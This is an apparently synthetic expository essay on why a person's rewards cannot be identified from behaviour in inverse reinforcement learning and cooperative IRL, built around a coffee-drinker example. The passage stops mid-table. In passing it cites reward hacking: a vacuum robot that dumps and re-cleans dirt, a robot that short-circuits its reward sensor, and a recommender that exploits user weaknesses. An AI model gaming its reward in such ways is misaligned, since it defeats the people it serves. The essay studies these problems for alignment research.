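# Identifiability limits of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and whether priors drawn from human affect can overcome them

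## What it means to learn a person's goals from behaviour

Two people may smoke the same amount every day even though one likes smoking and intends to carry on, while the other wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who sees only how much they smoke cannot tell them apart, yet a helper ought to treat them differently, since the first would welcome a full packet on the table and the second would be better off without it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used the smoker who wishes to quit to warn machine learning researchers that a model can predict such a person's behaviour well and still get wrong what the person values.

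Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the study of how to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model in which a machine has to help a person while still working out what that person wants. Interest in both comes partly from AI safety, because people are bad at writing down their goals for a machine, and a capable machine that pursues the wrong goal can do damage. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced CIRL, repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best strategy is to dump and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. People would not have to write the goal down if a machine could learn it from their behaviour.

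### Rewards, policies and regret

Both fields describe the world as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices under uncertainty. It has a set $S$ of states, which are the situations a person can be in, a set $A$ of actions, and a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those probabilities, but a modeller who thinks history matters can include it in the state. The process also has a reward function $R$, which gives each state and action a number, $R(s,a)$, that measures how good that action in that state is for the person.

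A policy, $\pi$, is a full description of what an agent does in every state. It may name one action per state, or give each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The value of a policy is the total reward that an agent following it collects on average from a given starting state:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Write $V_R^{*}(s)$ for the value of the best possible policy. Regret is then the value lost by acting on some other policy:

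$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose a household robot could give its owner 10 units of reward by making coffee, but it misreads the owner and makes tea, which is worth 6. Its regret is the difference, 4. Regret is a more useful measure of failure than the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one, because a robot can act correctly despite many errors in its inferred rewards, and an error in a single state can be enough to make it do something terrible there.

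### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a known reward function. IRL tries to infer the reward function from the policy or a record of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its usual form in 2000, which is to determine, from measurements of an actor's behaviour over time, the reward function that the actor is optimising. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives examples of people who face this problem, including economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health researchers who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and engineers who study expert helicopter pilots. They all have records of states and actions, but not of rewards.

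The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be its largest published application. Google estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Copying what people do, without learning a reward function, is of little use when a system has to do better than the people it learned from or act in places where nobody has shown it what to do. A reward function can carry over to such cases.

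No inference can begin until the observer assumes something about how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that every action is a best one. Real people slip, so most researchers use a softer version and assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, or "noisily rational": better actions are more likely, in proportion to the exponential of their value. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. The rule is

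$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a')\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the best actions more often. If two actions differ in value by one unit, the person takes the better one about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

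An observer who accepts this rule can use Bayes' theorem to infer the person's reward function from their actions. The observer assigns each candidate reward function a prior probability, then raises or lowers it according to how likely that candidate made the person's action. When two candidates make the action equally likely, as with the two smokers, observing it does not change their relative probability.

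The same formula has two different explanations. Economists, who arrived at it independently and call it dynamic discrete choice, assume that people always choose what is best for them and that the apparent noise comes from influences the observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent places some value on acting unpredictably. Kang proves that the two models predict exactly the same behaviour when their units are set to match, so an observer could not tell which is true from any record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust find the economists' explanation more natural, because it is unclear why a person should care about the randomness of a policy.

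### The cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two problems with having a robot learn a person's reward function by observation and then act on it as its own. The first is that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning would come to want coffee itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, harder problem is that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes the person acts as though alone, which leaves no room for teaching. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach the robot. A better lesson might include showing it where the spare coffee is and letting it try to make some, even if the attempt fails.

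Their answer was to define a CIRL game, which has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $S$ | the states of the world, which both players see |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | the actions open to the human and to the robot |
| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions |
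| $\Theta$ | the set of possible reward parameters; only the human observes the true one, $\theta$ |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | the reward, which is the same for both players |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | the prior: the probability of each starting state and reward parameter |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor |

The reward parameter $\theta$ is a number, or a list of numbers, that picks one reward function out of a family. In one of the paper's examples, the human wants office supplies and values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$, so a human with $\theta = 1$ cares only about paperclips.

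Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and $\theta$ from $P_0$, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward, and each sees the other's action. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the robot has to learn about $\theta$ from what the human does. Because the payoff is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither is written into the rules.

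Both players also know $P_0$. This common prior is a strong assumption because it means that the robot starts with the correct odds over what the human might want, and that the human knows those odds. The robot can never learn a reward function outside $\Theta$, whatever the human does.

Many later authors call the model an assistance game, and the details vary. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first at each step and the robot responds. Much of the work since 2016 has been on how to compute good strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the human's preferences may change from round to round. In the long run, these algorithms achieve about 63% of the reward of the best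 pair of policies, and under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The assistant in this version sees the reward after every round, which gives it far more information than the robot in the 2016 model has.

The definition of the game does not specify how a real person will act given $\theta$. To update its belief about $\theta$, however, the robot must estimate how likely each human action would be under each possible $\theta$, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that this depends on the human's entire policy. The optimal solution of the game provides these likelihoods for an ideal human who agreed on a strategy with the robot before learning $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players with such a strategy is infeasible in reality.

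### When behaviour identifies a reward

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the assumptions made, would determine it uniquely. Lack of identifiability is therefore a different problem from having too little data. A reward function and a description of the world determine a policy, and Rawat and Rust ask whether the policy in turn determines the reward function. If the data rule out some candidates but leave several, the reward is only partially identifiable. Counting the unknowns suggests that a policy may not be enough to determine the rewards. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find, but knowing all of the person's choice probabilities provides only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one.

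The ambiguity has three sources. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which choices are optimal, so an observer cannot learn the rewards' scale or zero point from behaviour. A person's behaviour in one environment may also be optimal under several reward functions that would lead to different choices elsewhere. Finally, an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is cannot tell whether they are pursuing one goal well or another badly.

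Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish representational ambiguity, which comes from the choice of units, from experimental ambiguity, which comes from observing too few environments. They regard representational ambiguity as superficial. Whether the rewards of four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 matters no more than whether a price is in dollars or cents. The only difficult case is a person who is indifferent to everything. Any behaviour is consistent with complete indifference, so no experiment can rule it out.

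Observing a person in too few environments is a more serious problem, though the observer can fix it if it can arrange new ones. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a block-building task in which a person who has one of two shapes in mind puts down the first block. Both shapes need a first block and the person does not mind where it goes, so the robot learns nothing from it, however rational it takes the person to be. Later moves or other tasks may show which shape the person wants. Kang shows that this kind of ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly how the person chooses, because behaviour in a single environment can only narrow the possible rewards to a family that all produce the same policy.

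Unknown rationality is harder to deal with. Evans and colleagues imagined a diner who sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. The same chain has a branch closer to where the diner started, and someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone there. Perhaps the diner wanted the café and gave in to temptation. In a related example, the diner chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, while a model that ignored temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The models reached different conclusions from the same data because they made different assumptions about the diner's mind.

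Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; conference version 2018) added a third source of ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their terms, a planner $p$ is the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$. Every planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ that yields the person's policy is a candidate explanation of it. Observing the person in more environments may not help, because a pair can match the behaviour in all of them.

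Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the CIRL game and study optimal play in it, but they do not prove that a robot cannot learn what the human wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove an impossibility result for IRL, which is that any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner. The limit on CIRL comes from applying their result to the game. The robot's evidence about $\theta$ is the human's behaviour, and if the robot assumes nothing about the human's planner, that behaviour fits every $\theta$. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already made a narrower criticism of CIRL, that the game involves a single environment and so inherits IRL's trouble with identifying rewards.

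### Affect as a source of assumptions

Besides making choices, people smile, wince and sigh, and these signs might carry information about what they want that their choices lack. Psychologists use the word affect for feelings experienced as good or bad. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how feelings enter into judgements, compares affect to an alarm system, in which bad feeling signals a possible threat and good feeling signals that all is well. Affect includes emotions, which are usually brief and directed at something specific, and moods, which last longer and may be about nothing specific. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* describes affect along two dimensions, valence (from pleasure to displeasure) and arousal (from calm to activated). Anger and sadness, for example, are both unpleasant but differ in arousal. Valence is the more promising dimension for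 working out what someone wants, because it already sorts experiences into better and worse.

The smoker may feel relief while smoking and remorse an hour later, and a robot that detects both must still interpret them and decide how to weigh each as evidence. Any assumption that settles this before learning starts is part of the robot's inductive bias, which *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) explains as the prior assumptions that help a learning algorithm choose one hypothesis over another. A structural prior is an inductive bias about people and their goals. It restricts or weights the possible reward functions, the possible planners, or the ways either can relate to the evidence. The Boltzmann rule is a structural prior on planners, and a rule that lasting remorse counts against the act that caused it would also be a structural prior.

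Some structural priors are factual claims that research could confirm or refute, such as the claim that people in pain tend to grimace. Others are what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These determine what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. The rule about remorse looks like one of these, because it favours the smoker's later self over the earlier one. Can a CIRL robot whose structural priors include facts about human affect identify what a person wants, or at least narrow the candidates enough to keep regret low? If so, how much does that depend on the facts, and how much on the normative assumptions that come with them?

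## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants

Suppose a person has two hot drinks a day, one in the morning and one in the evening, and always picks coffee over tea. The obvious explanation is that they like coffee better. Another is that they enjoy coffee in the morning but drink it in the evening out of habit, and would sleep better with tea. Watching them for another year would not show which explanation is right, because both predict coffee every time.

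In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), an early version of their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task easier by assuming that the observer knows the person's whole policy from the start and so can predict what the person would do in any situation. The observer only has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. The model has finitely many states and actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person always takes the same action in the same state, although the results do not depend on this last restriction.

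The coffee drinker has two states, morning and evening, and two actions, coffee and tea. Their policy, $\dot\pi$, is coffee in both states. This example assumes that the story about habit is true. The person's reward function, $\dot R$, assigns 1 to morning coffee, 0 to morning tea, 0 to evening coffee and ½ to evening tea. Their planner, $\dot p$, finds the better drink for the morning and repeats it in the evening. This planner and reward function together produce coffee twice a day, so $\dot p(\dot R) = \dot\pi$, and most people would regard the pair as a sensible explanation.

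### Any reward function fits any policy

Theorem 1 of the published paper is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function $R$, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

Suppose the coffee drinker detests coffee, so that every coffee is worth −1 and every tea 1. Given this reward function, a planner that always chooses coffee produces exactly the behaviour the observer sees. The proof is easy because the definition of a planner does not require it to choose well, or even to use the reward function it is given.

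The observer can use the policy to rule out the pair in which the person detests coffee and always picks what they like best, because such a person would choose tea. But its conclusions always take the form "either the person wants this, or they plan like that". Armstrong and Mindermann found conclusions of this kind in the restaurant study by Evans and colleagues. One was that either the person's choices were very noisy or the person failed to foresee their own temptation. Evans and colleagues could still infer preferences reasonably well because they considered only six planners, none of which worked against the person's own wants.

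Beliefs make the problem harder. The coffee drinker may think that the evening jar contains decaffeinated coffee, in which case their choice reflects a false belief rather than a bad habit. False beliefs are part of the planner $p$. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats beliefs separately and finds that behaviour may only partially identify them too. An analyst has to fix either the reward or the beliefs using other information before behaviour can reveal the other. Economists can sometimes fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a game in which the player who serves earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Given this reward, and some restrictions on what the player may believe, an analyst can infer the player's beliefs from their choices.

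### The cost of a wrong guess

Armstrong and Mindermann's bound on regret shows that, in the worst case, the candidate reward functions recommend such different actions that a robot unable to identify the right one may do substantial harm. The idea comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a possibly false version of their reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A robot that has no idea how its sensor fails cannot tell whether the shower reading is false and the true reward there is low, or whether the false reading is the one it gets for baking cakes instead.

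Everitt and colleagues' proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image, in which every good state is bad and the sensor errs in the opposite way. The agent sees the same readings in both worlds, and any true reward it gains in one is lost in the other. They counted a misreading in a CIRL game as a case of the same problem. A robot might interpret something the human does in one situation as a wish to stay there, and conclude that the situation is far more desirable than it is.

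Armstrong and Mindermann put the planner in the place of the faulty sensor. Let $\pi$ now be any policy that the robot might follow on the person's behalf. Its value under $R$ and its value under $-R$, which reverses the sign of every reward, add up to zero. Adding the two regrets therefore gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V_R^{*} + V_{-R}^{*}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on what the robot does. It is also the largest regret that any policy could have under $R$, since the worst possible policy for $R$ is the best one for $-R$. At least one of the two regrets on the left must be half of this total or more. Choosing the $R$ that makes the total as large as possible gives the theorem:

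$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Every reward function $R$ is compatible with the person's behaviour (Theorem 1), so observing that behaviour does not shrink the set over which the robot must take this maximum.

The largest possible regret in the coffee example is 4 a day, because there are two drinks and the best and worst choices for each can differ in value by 2. A robot that always makes coffee has this regret if each coffee is worth −1 and each tea 1, as does one that always makes tea if the values are reversed. A robot that ignores the person's past behaviour and tosses a fair coin for each drink has an expected regret of 2 a day in both cases, the lowest worst case the theorem allows.

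This bound covers only the worst case. A robot that assigns a very low probability to anyone drinking coffee twice a day while detesting it can expect to do much better on average. But its confidence comes from its prior assumptions about people, since the policy fits someone who hates coffee as well as someone who loves it.

One of the paper's referees at NeurIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, thought this part of the work was hardly new, because the corruption function of Everitt and colleagues plays the same role as the planner and moving the theorem from one setting to the other took little effort. The referee's report, which is public, advised emphasising the claim about simplicity instead.

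### Three degenerate explanations

That claim rests on three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy at all. They are called degenerate because they fit it without explaining it.

The zero-reward pair assigns every action a reward of 0 and uses an "indifferent" planner $p_{\dot\pi}$, which returns the policy $\dot\pi$ for any reward function. In this example, the person has coffee twice a day but does not care whether they have it.

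In the greedy pair, the person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward function $R_{\dot\pi}$ gives 1 to the action the policy picks in each state and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Coffee is worth 1 and tea 0 in both the morning and the evening, so the planner picks coffee both times.

The reversed pair negates both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so that $-p_g$ always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under $-R_{\dot\pi}$ coffee is worth −1 and tea 0, so this planner also picks coffee. In symbols, $(-p_g)(-R_{\dot\pi}) = p_g(R_{\dot\pi}) = \dot\pi$. The reversed pair describes a person who always takes the action they like least.

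All three pairs predict the same two cups of coffee, but they lead to different actions once a robot takes over the kitchen. Here is the robot's daily regret for each reward function it might act on, depending on which one is true:

| Robot acts on | Morning drink, evening drink | Regret if $\dot R$ is true | Regret if $R_{\dot\pi}$ is true | Regret if $-R_{\dot\pi}$ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
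| $\dot R$ (sensible) | coffee, tea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $0$ (zero-reward) | a coin toss each time | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| $R_{\dot\pi}$ (greedy) | coffee, coffee | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| $-R_{\dot\pi}$ (reversed) | tea, tea | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The zero-reward robot could break the tie in some way other than a coin toss, because all drinks are equally good if the person wants nothing. The greedy robot does less damage than the others when $\dot R$ is true, but it repeats the evening mistake forever. The reversed robot takes away the one cup that the person enjoys. If they complained, it would treat the complaint as another mistake, because it assumes that they always act against what they want.

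A robot that acts on the greedy pair resembles a recommendation system that treats whatever people click on as what they want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated such a system, which picked one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each simulated user had five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. When the system was given all of these and chose the video the user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of its videos but were left about 2.4 units of reward a day worse off than if they had done something else. When a system chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% of its videos but were left about 3 units better off.

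These results describe invented users, and the size of the effects depends on the numbers chosen for the model. The model's structure is more instructive. The chance that a user finishes a video falls in exactly the same way whether the mismatch is in preferences or in weaknesses. Swapping the two labels would leave every viewing record the same, but the system would then have to serve what it had previously counted as weaknesses.

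### Why a preference for simplicity does not choose between them

Theorems showing that learning requires assumptions seldom cause problems in practice. No prediction method works on every conceivable set of data, but real data tend to have some simple structure, so methods that favour simple explanations do well. One might expect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, to rule out the coffee-hater explanation in the same way.

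*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives one justification for Occam's razor. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible observations, while a simpler one makes narrower predictions and gains more probability when they come true. That advantage disappears here because every compatible pair predicts the person's policy exactly. Any preference for the sensible pair must come from the length of its description.

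The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. For a computer language $L$, the complexity $K_L(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program in $L$ that outputs $x$. A simplicity prior based on this measure gives each planner-reward pair $(p,R)$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K_L(p,R)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

The results hold for "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations need only short code. These operations are applying a planner to a reward function, turning a program for a policy into one of the degenerate pairs, and negating a planner and a reward function. Let $c$ be a number of bits large enough to encode any one of them.

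Proposition 7 is that the degenerate pairs are all close to the lowest complexity that any compatible pair can have. Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair $(p,R)$ can obtain the policy by applying $p$ to $R$, so the policy cannot be much more complex than the pair. Anyone who has a program for the policy can build the zero-reward pair or the greedy pair from it with a few more lines. Putting these steps together gives, for every compatible pair,

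$$K_L(p_{\dot\pi}, 0) \;\le\; K_L(\dot\pi) + c \;\le\; K_L(p,R) + 2c$$

The same holds for the greedy pair, and the reversed pair needs at most $c$ more bits for its minus signs. The degenerate explanations are therefore longer than the shortest possible one by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the person is.

Proposition 8 concerns the sensible pair. If $(\dot p, \dot R)$ fits the policy, so does $(-\dot p, -\dot R)$, and the two differ in complexity by at most $c$, since adding or removing minus signs is cheap. The same is true of every pair, and the consequence for a robot that learns by Bayes' theorem is severe. Each pair that supports $R$ has a partner of nearly equal weight that supports $-R$, so whatever the person does,

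$$2^{-c} \;\le\; \frac{P(R \mid \dot\pi)}{P(-R \mid \dot\pi)} \;\le\; 2^{c}$$

If reversing a pair adds three bits to its description, the odds between a reward function and its opposite can never exceed 8 to 1. A CIRL robot that used this prior, and whose set of possible reward functions included both, could watch a person drink coffee for a lifetime without becoming confident that the person wanted it.

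One might object that the greedy pair is short to write down but slow to run. To choose a drink, its planner has to work out the reward of each available action, and each time it must run the whole program for the person's policy. With two drinks that means two runs, and with a thousand possible actions a thousand. Some measures of complexity penalise such waste. One of them, $Kt_L$, adds the logarithm of the running time $t$ to the length $l$ of the two programs, and another, $KT_L$, adds the running time itself:

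$$Kt_L(p,R) = \min\,\big[\,l(p) + l(R) + \log t\,\big], \qquad KT_L(p,R) = \min\,\big[\,l(p) + l(R) + t\,\big]$$

Neither measure helps, according to Proposition 10, for which Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch a proof. The zero-reward pair is unaffected because its planner doesn't use the reward function and runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two pairs are unaffected only if the planner can read the reward function's source code. If it detects that the code is just a wrapper around a program for the policy, it runs that program once and copies the answer. Measures that limit the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, also fail, because the zero-reward pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has an equally trivial planner.

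Machine learning engineers use regularisation, which penalises a model for complexity while it is learning, instead of Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Introducing Armstrong's blog post on the result, the researcher Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof does not clearly apply to every kind of regularisation, but he thought it suggested that regularisation would fail too.

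### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

Propositions 7 and 8 leave open the possibility that the sensible pair is simpler than the degenerate ones. The shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might work by representing what they want and how they plan. A degenerate pair would then have to be built by adding to that program, which would make it slightly more complex than the sensible pair. The argument about simplicity depends mainly on whether this happens, and the published paper addresses it only with a conjecture. Conjecture 9 is that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, no reasonable planner-reward pair is close to the lowest possible complexity.

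The early version of the paper contained a theorem to this effect, but it needed a strong assumption about the list of mistakes a person makes under a given explanation. Each entry in the list is the reward of the action the person takes in a state minus the reward of the best available action. For the coffee drinker, the sensible pair gives 0 for the morning and −½ for the evening. The zero-reward and greedy pairs give 0 throughout, and the reversed pair gives −1 throughout. For a real person, the sensible pair's list would cover every situation they could meet and reflect hundreds of biases. The theorem assumes that a program that outputs both the policy and this list must be much longer than one that outputs the policy alone. If so, the sensible pair must be longer than all three degenerate pairs, because it contains this list and their lists are trivial.

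The referee who had questioned the novelty of the regret bound also objected that the submission did not justify this assumption, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing. The constants in the proof could also be large, in which case "close to the simplest" might cover an enormous number of pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative reasons for the conjecture. A sensible pair has much more structure than the degenerate pairs, including the extent of each bias and some account of how the person plans ahead. It also contains information that is absent from the policy, such as that an extra cup of coffee at night is a mistake while paying more for a better coffee is a matter of taste. Philosophers and economists have tried for years to write down how wants and errors combine in human behaviour, without much success.

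These reasons make the conjecture plausible, but they are weaker than they look. The sensible pair is complicated, but it need not be longer than the alternatives, because the policy is also complicated and every alternative has to reproduce it. Gorman and Armstrong restate the point about information as $H(R,p) > H(\pi)$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The inequality means that an observer is more uncertain about the pair than about the policy. This confirms that the policy does not determine the pair, but it does not show which pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a simple way to derive the list of a person's mistakes from their policy would undermine the argument. Nobody has found one so far, which is some evidence for the conjecture but far from a proof.

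Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments or human subjects. The complaint does not apply to Theorem 1 or the regret bound, which hold for any agent. It is a fairer criticism of Conjecture 9, which is a claim about people.

### Objections and replies

Description length depends on the language used, so which explanation is simplest does too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that an equation that is simple in one coordinate system may be complicated in another. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further, holding that complexity is entirely a matter of interpretation because it measures a thing's form and not what the thing does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that simplicity depends on the language. Some languages certainly make the sensible pair exceptionally short, for instance one with a built-in symbol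 for what humans count as a mistake. But whoever designed that language would already have had to know what humans count as a mistake, so the language would still contain the missing assumption. Proposition 8 holds in any language where a minus sign adds little to the description length.

Some people who heard the argument suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, since each has nearly all of its complexity in one half. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that degenerate pairs can be mixed. The coffee drinker might be indifferent in the morning, with a planner that chooses coffee whatever the reward, and greedy in the evening, with a reward of 1 for coffee. One could divide a lifetime's situations between the two pairs in any proportion, and so split the complexity between planner and reward as desired. Such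 a mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler. They add that most suggestions of this kind came from a wish to avoid the theorem, not from a principled view of what planners and rewards are like.

Several readers of Armstrong's post proposed a more natural requirement, that the planner be good at getting what the person wants. This rules out the reversed pair, but the greedy pair satisfies it perfectly and does better than the sensible pair, whose planner gets the wrong drink every evening. Another reader thought plain facts would be enough. For example, a person who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich evidently did not want to stab themselves. Armstrong answered that one can exclude any particular reward function with at most one bit of information, but that a vast number would remain, many of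 them simpler than the sensible one. An observer who kept excluding them would end up writing the sensible reward function by hand. The two did not agree on how many such facts it would take, and the theorem does not give a number.

Simplicity is still useful in physics, where a similar argument might seem to apply. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they could adopt a "law" that merely lists everything that has ever happened. But that list would fail at the next experiment, where a good law succeeds, whereas rival planner-reward pairs agree about every situation the person could ever face. The comparison does weaken one of the reasons for Conjecture 9. The true laws of nature are also complicated, and their complexity is no reason to doubt that they are the shortest account of what happens.

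People work out what others want all day long, and this is perhaps the most common objection to the claim that behaviour alone cannot reveal it. One reader of Armstrong's post replied that this works only among people who are already alike. Armstrong and Mindermann answer more directly that people succeed because they do not rely on behaviour alone. People broadly agree on which actions are irrational and on how to read emotions and biases, and they use this shared understanding to interpret what they see. It is imperfect but far from random. Anyone who sees a person red in the face and shouting insults will assume that the person is angry and that this is not a good thing. Gorman and Armstrong remark that such assumptions seem too trivial to state, but a machine without them has to get them from somewhere. People's success in reading one another is good evidence that workable assumptions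 exist, but it does not contradict the theorem.

### From what people do to what they want

The philosopher David Hume observed that purely factual statements cannot imply a conclusion about what ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of this gap, with a person's behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". To infer the reward function from behaviour, an observer needs an assumption about how the reward function influences behaviour, which the planner provides.

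The parallel is not exact, because Hume was writing about morality, and whether the coffee drinker would be better off with tea looks more like a question about the coffee drinker than about right and wrong. But calling the evening cup a mistake still applies a standard, and the record of cups does not contain that standard. Armstrong illustrates this with a much simpler agent, whose entire program is to press one of two buttons and switch to the other whenever an outsider presses a third. The agent may want the first button, in which case the outsider interferes with it by making it switch. It may want the second, in which case the outsider sets it free. Or the switch may change what it wants. Knowing every fact about the program does not rule out any of these three readings. A reader suggested checking whether the switch reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness, which would show that it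 had been damaged, but this settles the question only for someone who already accepts that what harms fitness is a malfunction.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) considers a way round Hume's is-ought gap that CIRL seems to take, in which a designer assumes a framework of values at the start and uses data only to fill in the details. An assistance game does this by assuming that the human has a reward function and leaving the robot to estimate it. The paper argues that this assumption is itself a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice. That seems right, but such a commitment can be reasonable, and the theorem gives no grounds for rejecting one that is.

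Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which they define as assumptions that let the observer distinguish between two pairs $(p,R)$ and $(p',R')$ even though $p(R) = p'(R')$. Observation alone cannot supply such an assumption, because both pairs produce the same behaviour. Its simplest mathematical form is a change to the prior over pairs. By this definition, even the Boltzmann rule is a normative assumption, because it determines which of the coffee drinker's cups count as slips.

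Asking people what they want does not remove the need for assumptions. *Normative assumptions* points out that people sometimes lie, mislead or withhold part of the truth, and that biases affect their opinions about themselves as well as their actions. If the coffee drinker says "I wish I had chosen tea", the zero-reward pair accounts for the remark as one more behaviour. The observer has to assume that the remark is about the reward function, and that it deserves more weight than what the person does that evening if the two conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a similar assumption for expressions of regret and embarrassment.

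Other assumptions are less obvious. Gorman and Armstrong list rules for settling conflicts within a person (for example, that moral values outrank tastes), for removing prejudices the person would rather not have, and for extending preferences to situations nobody has met before. They think writing a complete list by hand would be prohibitively complex. They also suspect that programmers already add such rules without noticing, whenever they correct an "obvious" error or attach an "obvious" label to data.

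Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions would greatly reduce the number of candidate pairs, at which point simplicity becomes useful again. Once an observer accepts that the coffee drinker's complaints about lying awake count against the evening cup, reading all such complaints the same way is simpler than inventing a new meaning for each.

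## The case that a known model of the person makes rewards recoverable

Most research on IRL avoids the problem of the unknown planner by assuming a particular one, such as a person who follows the Boltzmann rule with a known $\beta$. An observer with unlimited data could then recover nearly all of the reward function, provided the observer can watch the person in enough different circumstances.

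### What one environment reveals

Suppose the coffee drinker now chooses between coffee and tea many times a day, and is either alert or drowsy at each choice. Coffee makes them alert by the next choice and tea makes them drowsy. The observer knows that $\gamma = ½$ and $\beta = 1$, and sees the person pick coffee 73% of the time in both states. At least three reward functions fit:

| Explanation | Reward when alert (coffee, tea) | Reward when drowsy (coffee, tea) | Chance of coffee | Chance of coffee if it is decaffeinated |
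|---|---|---|---|---|
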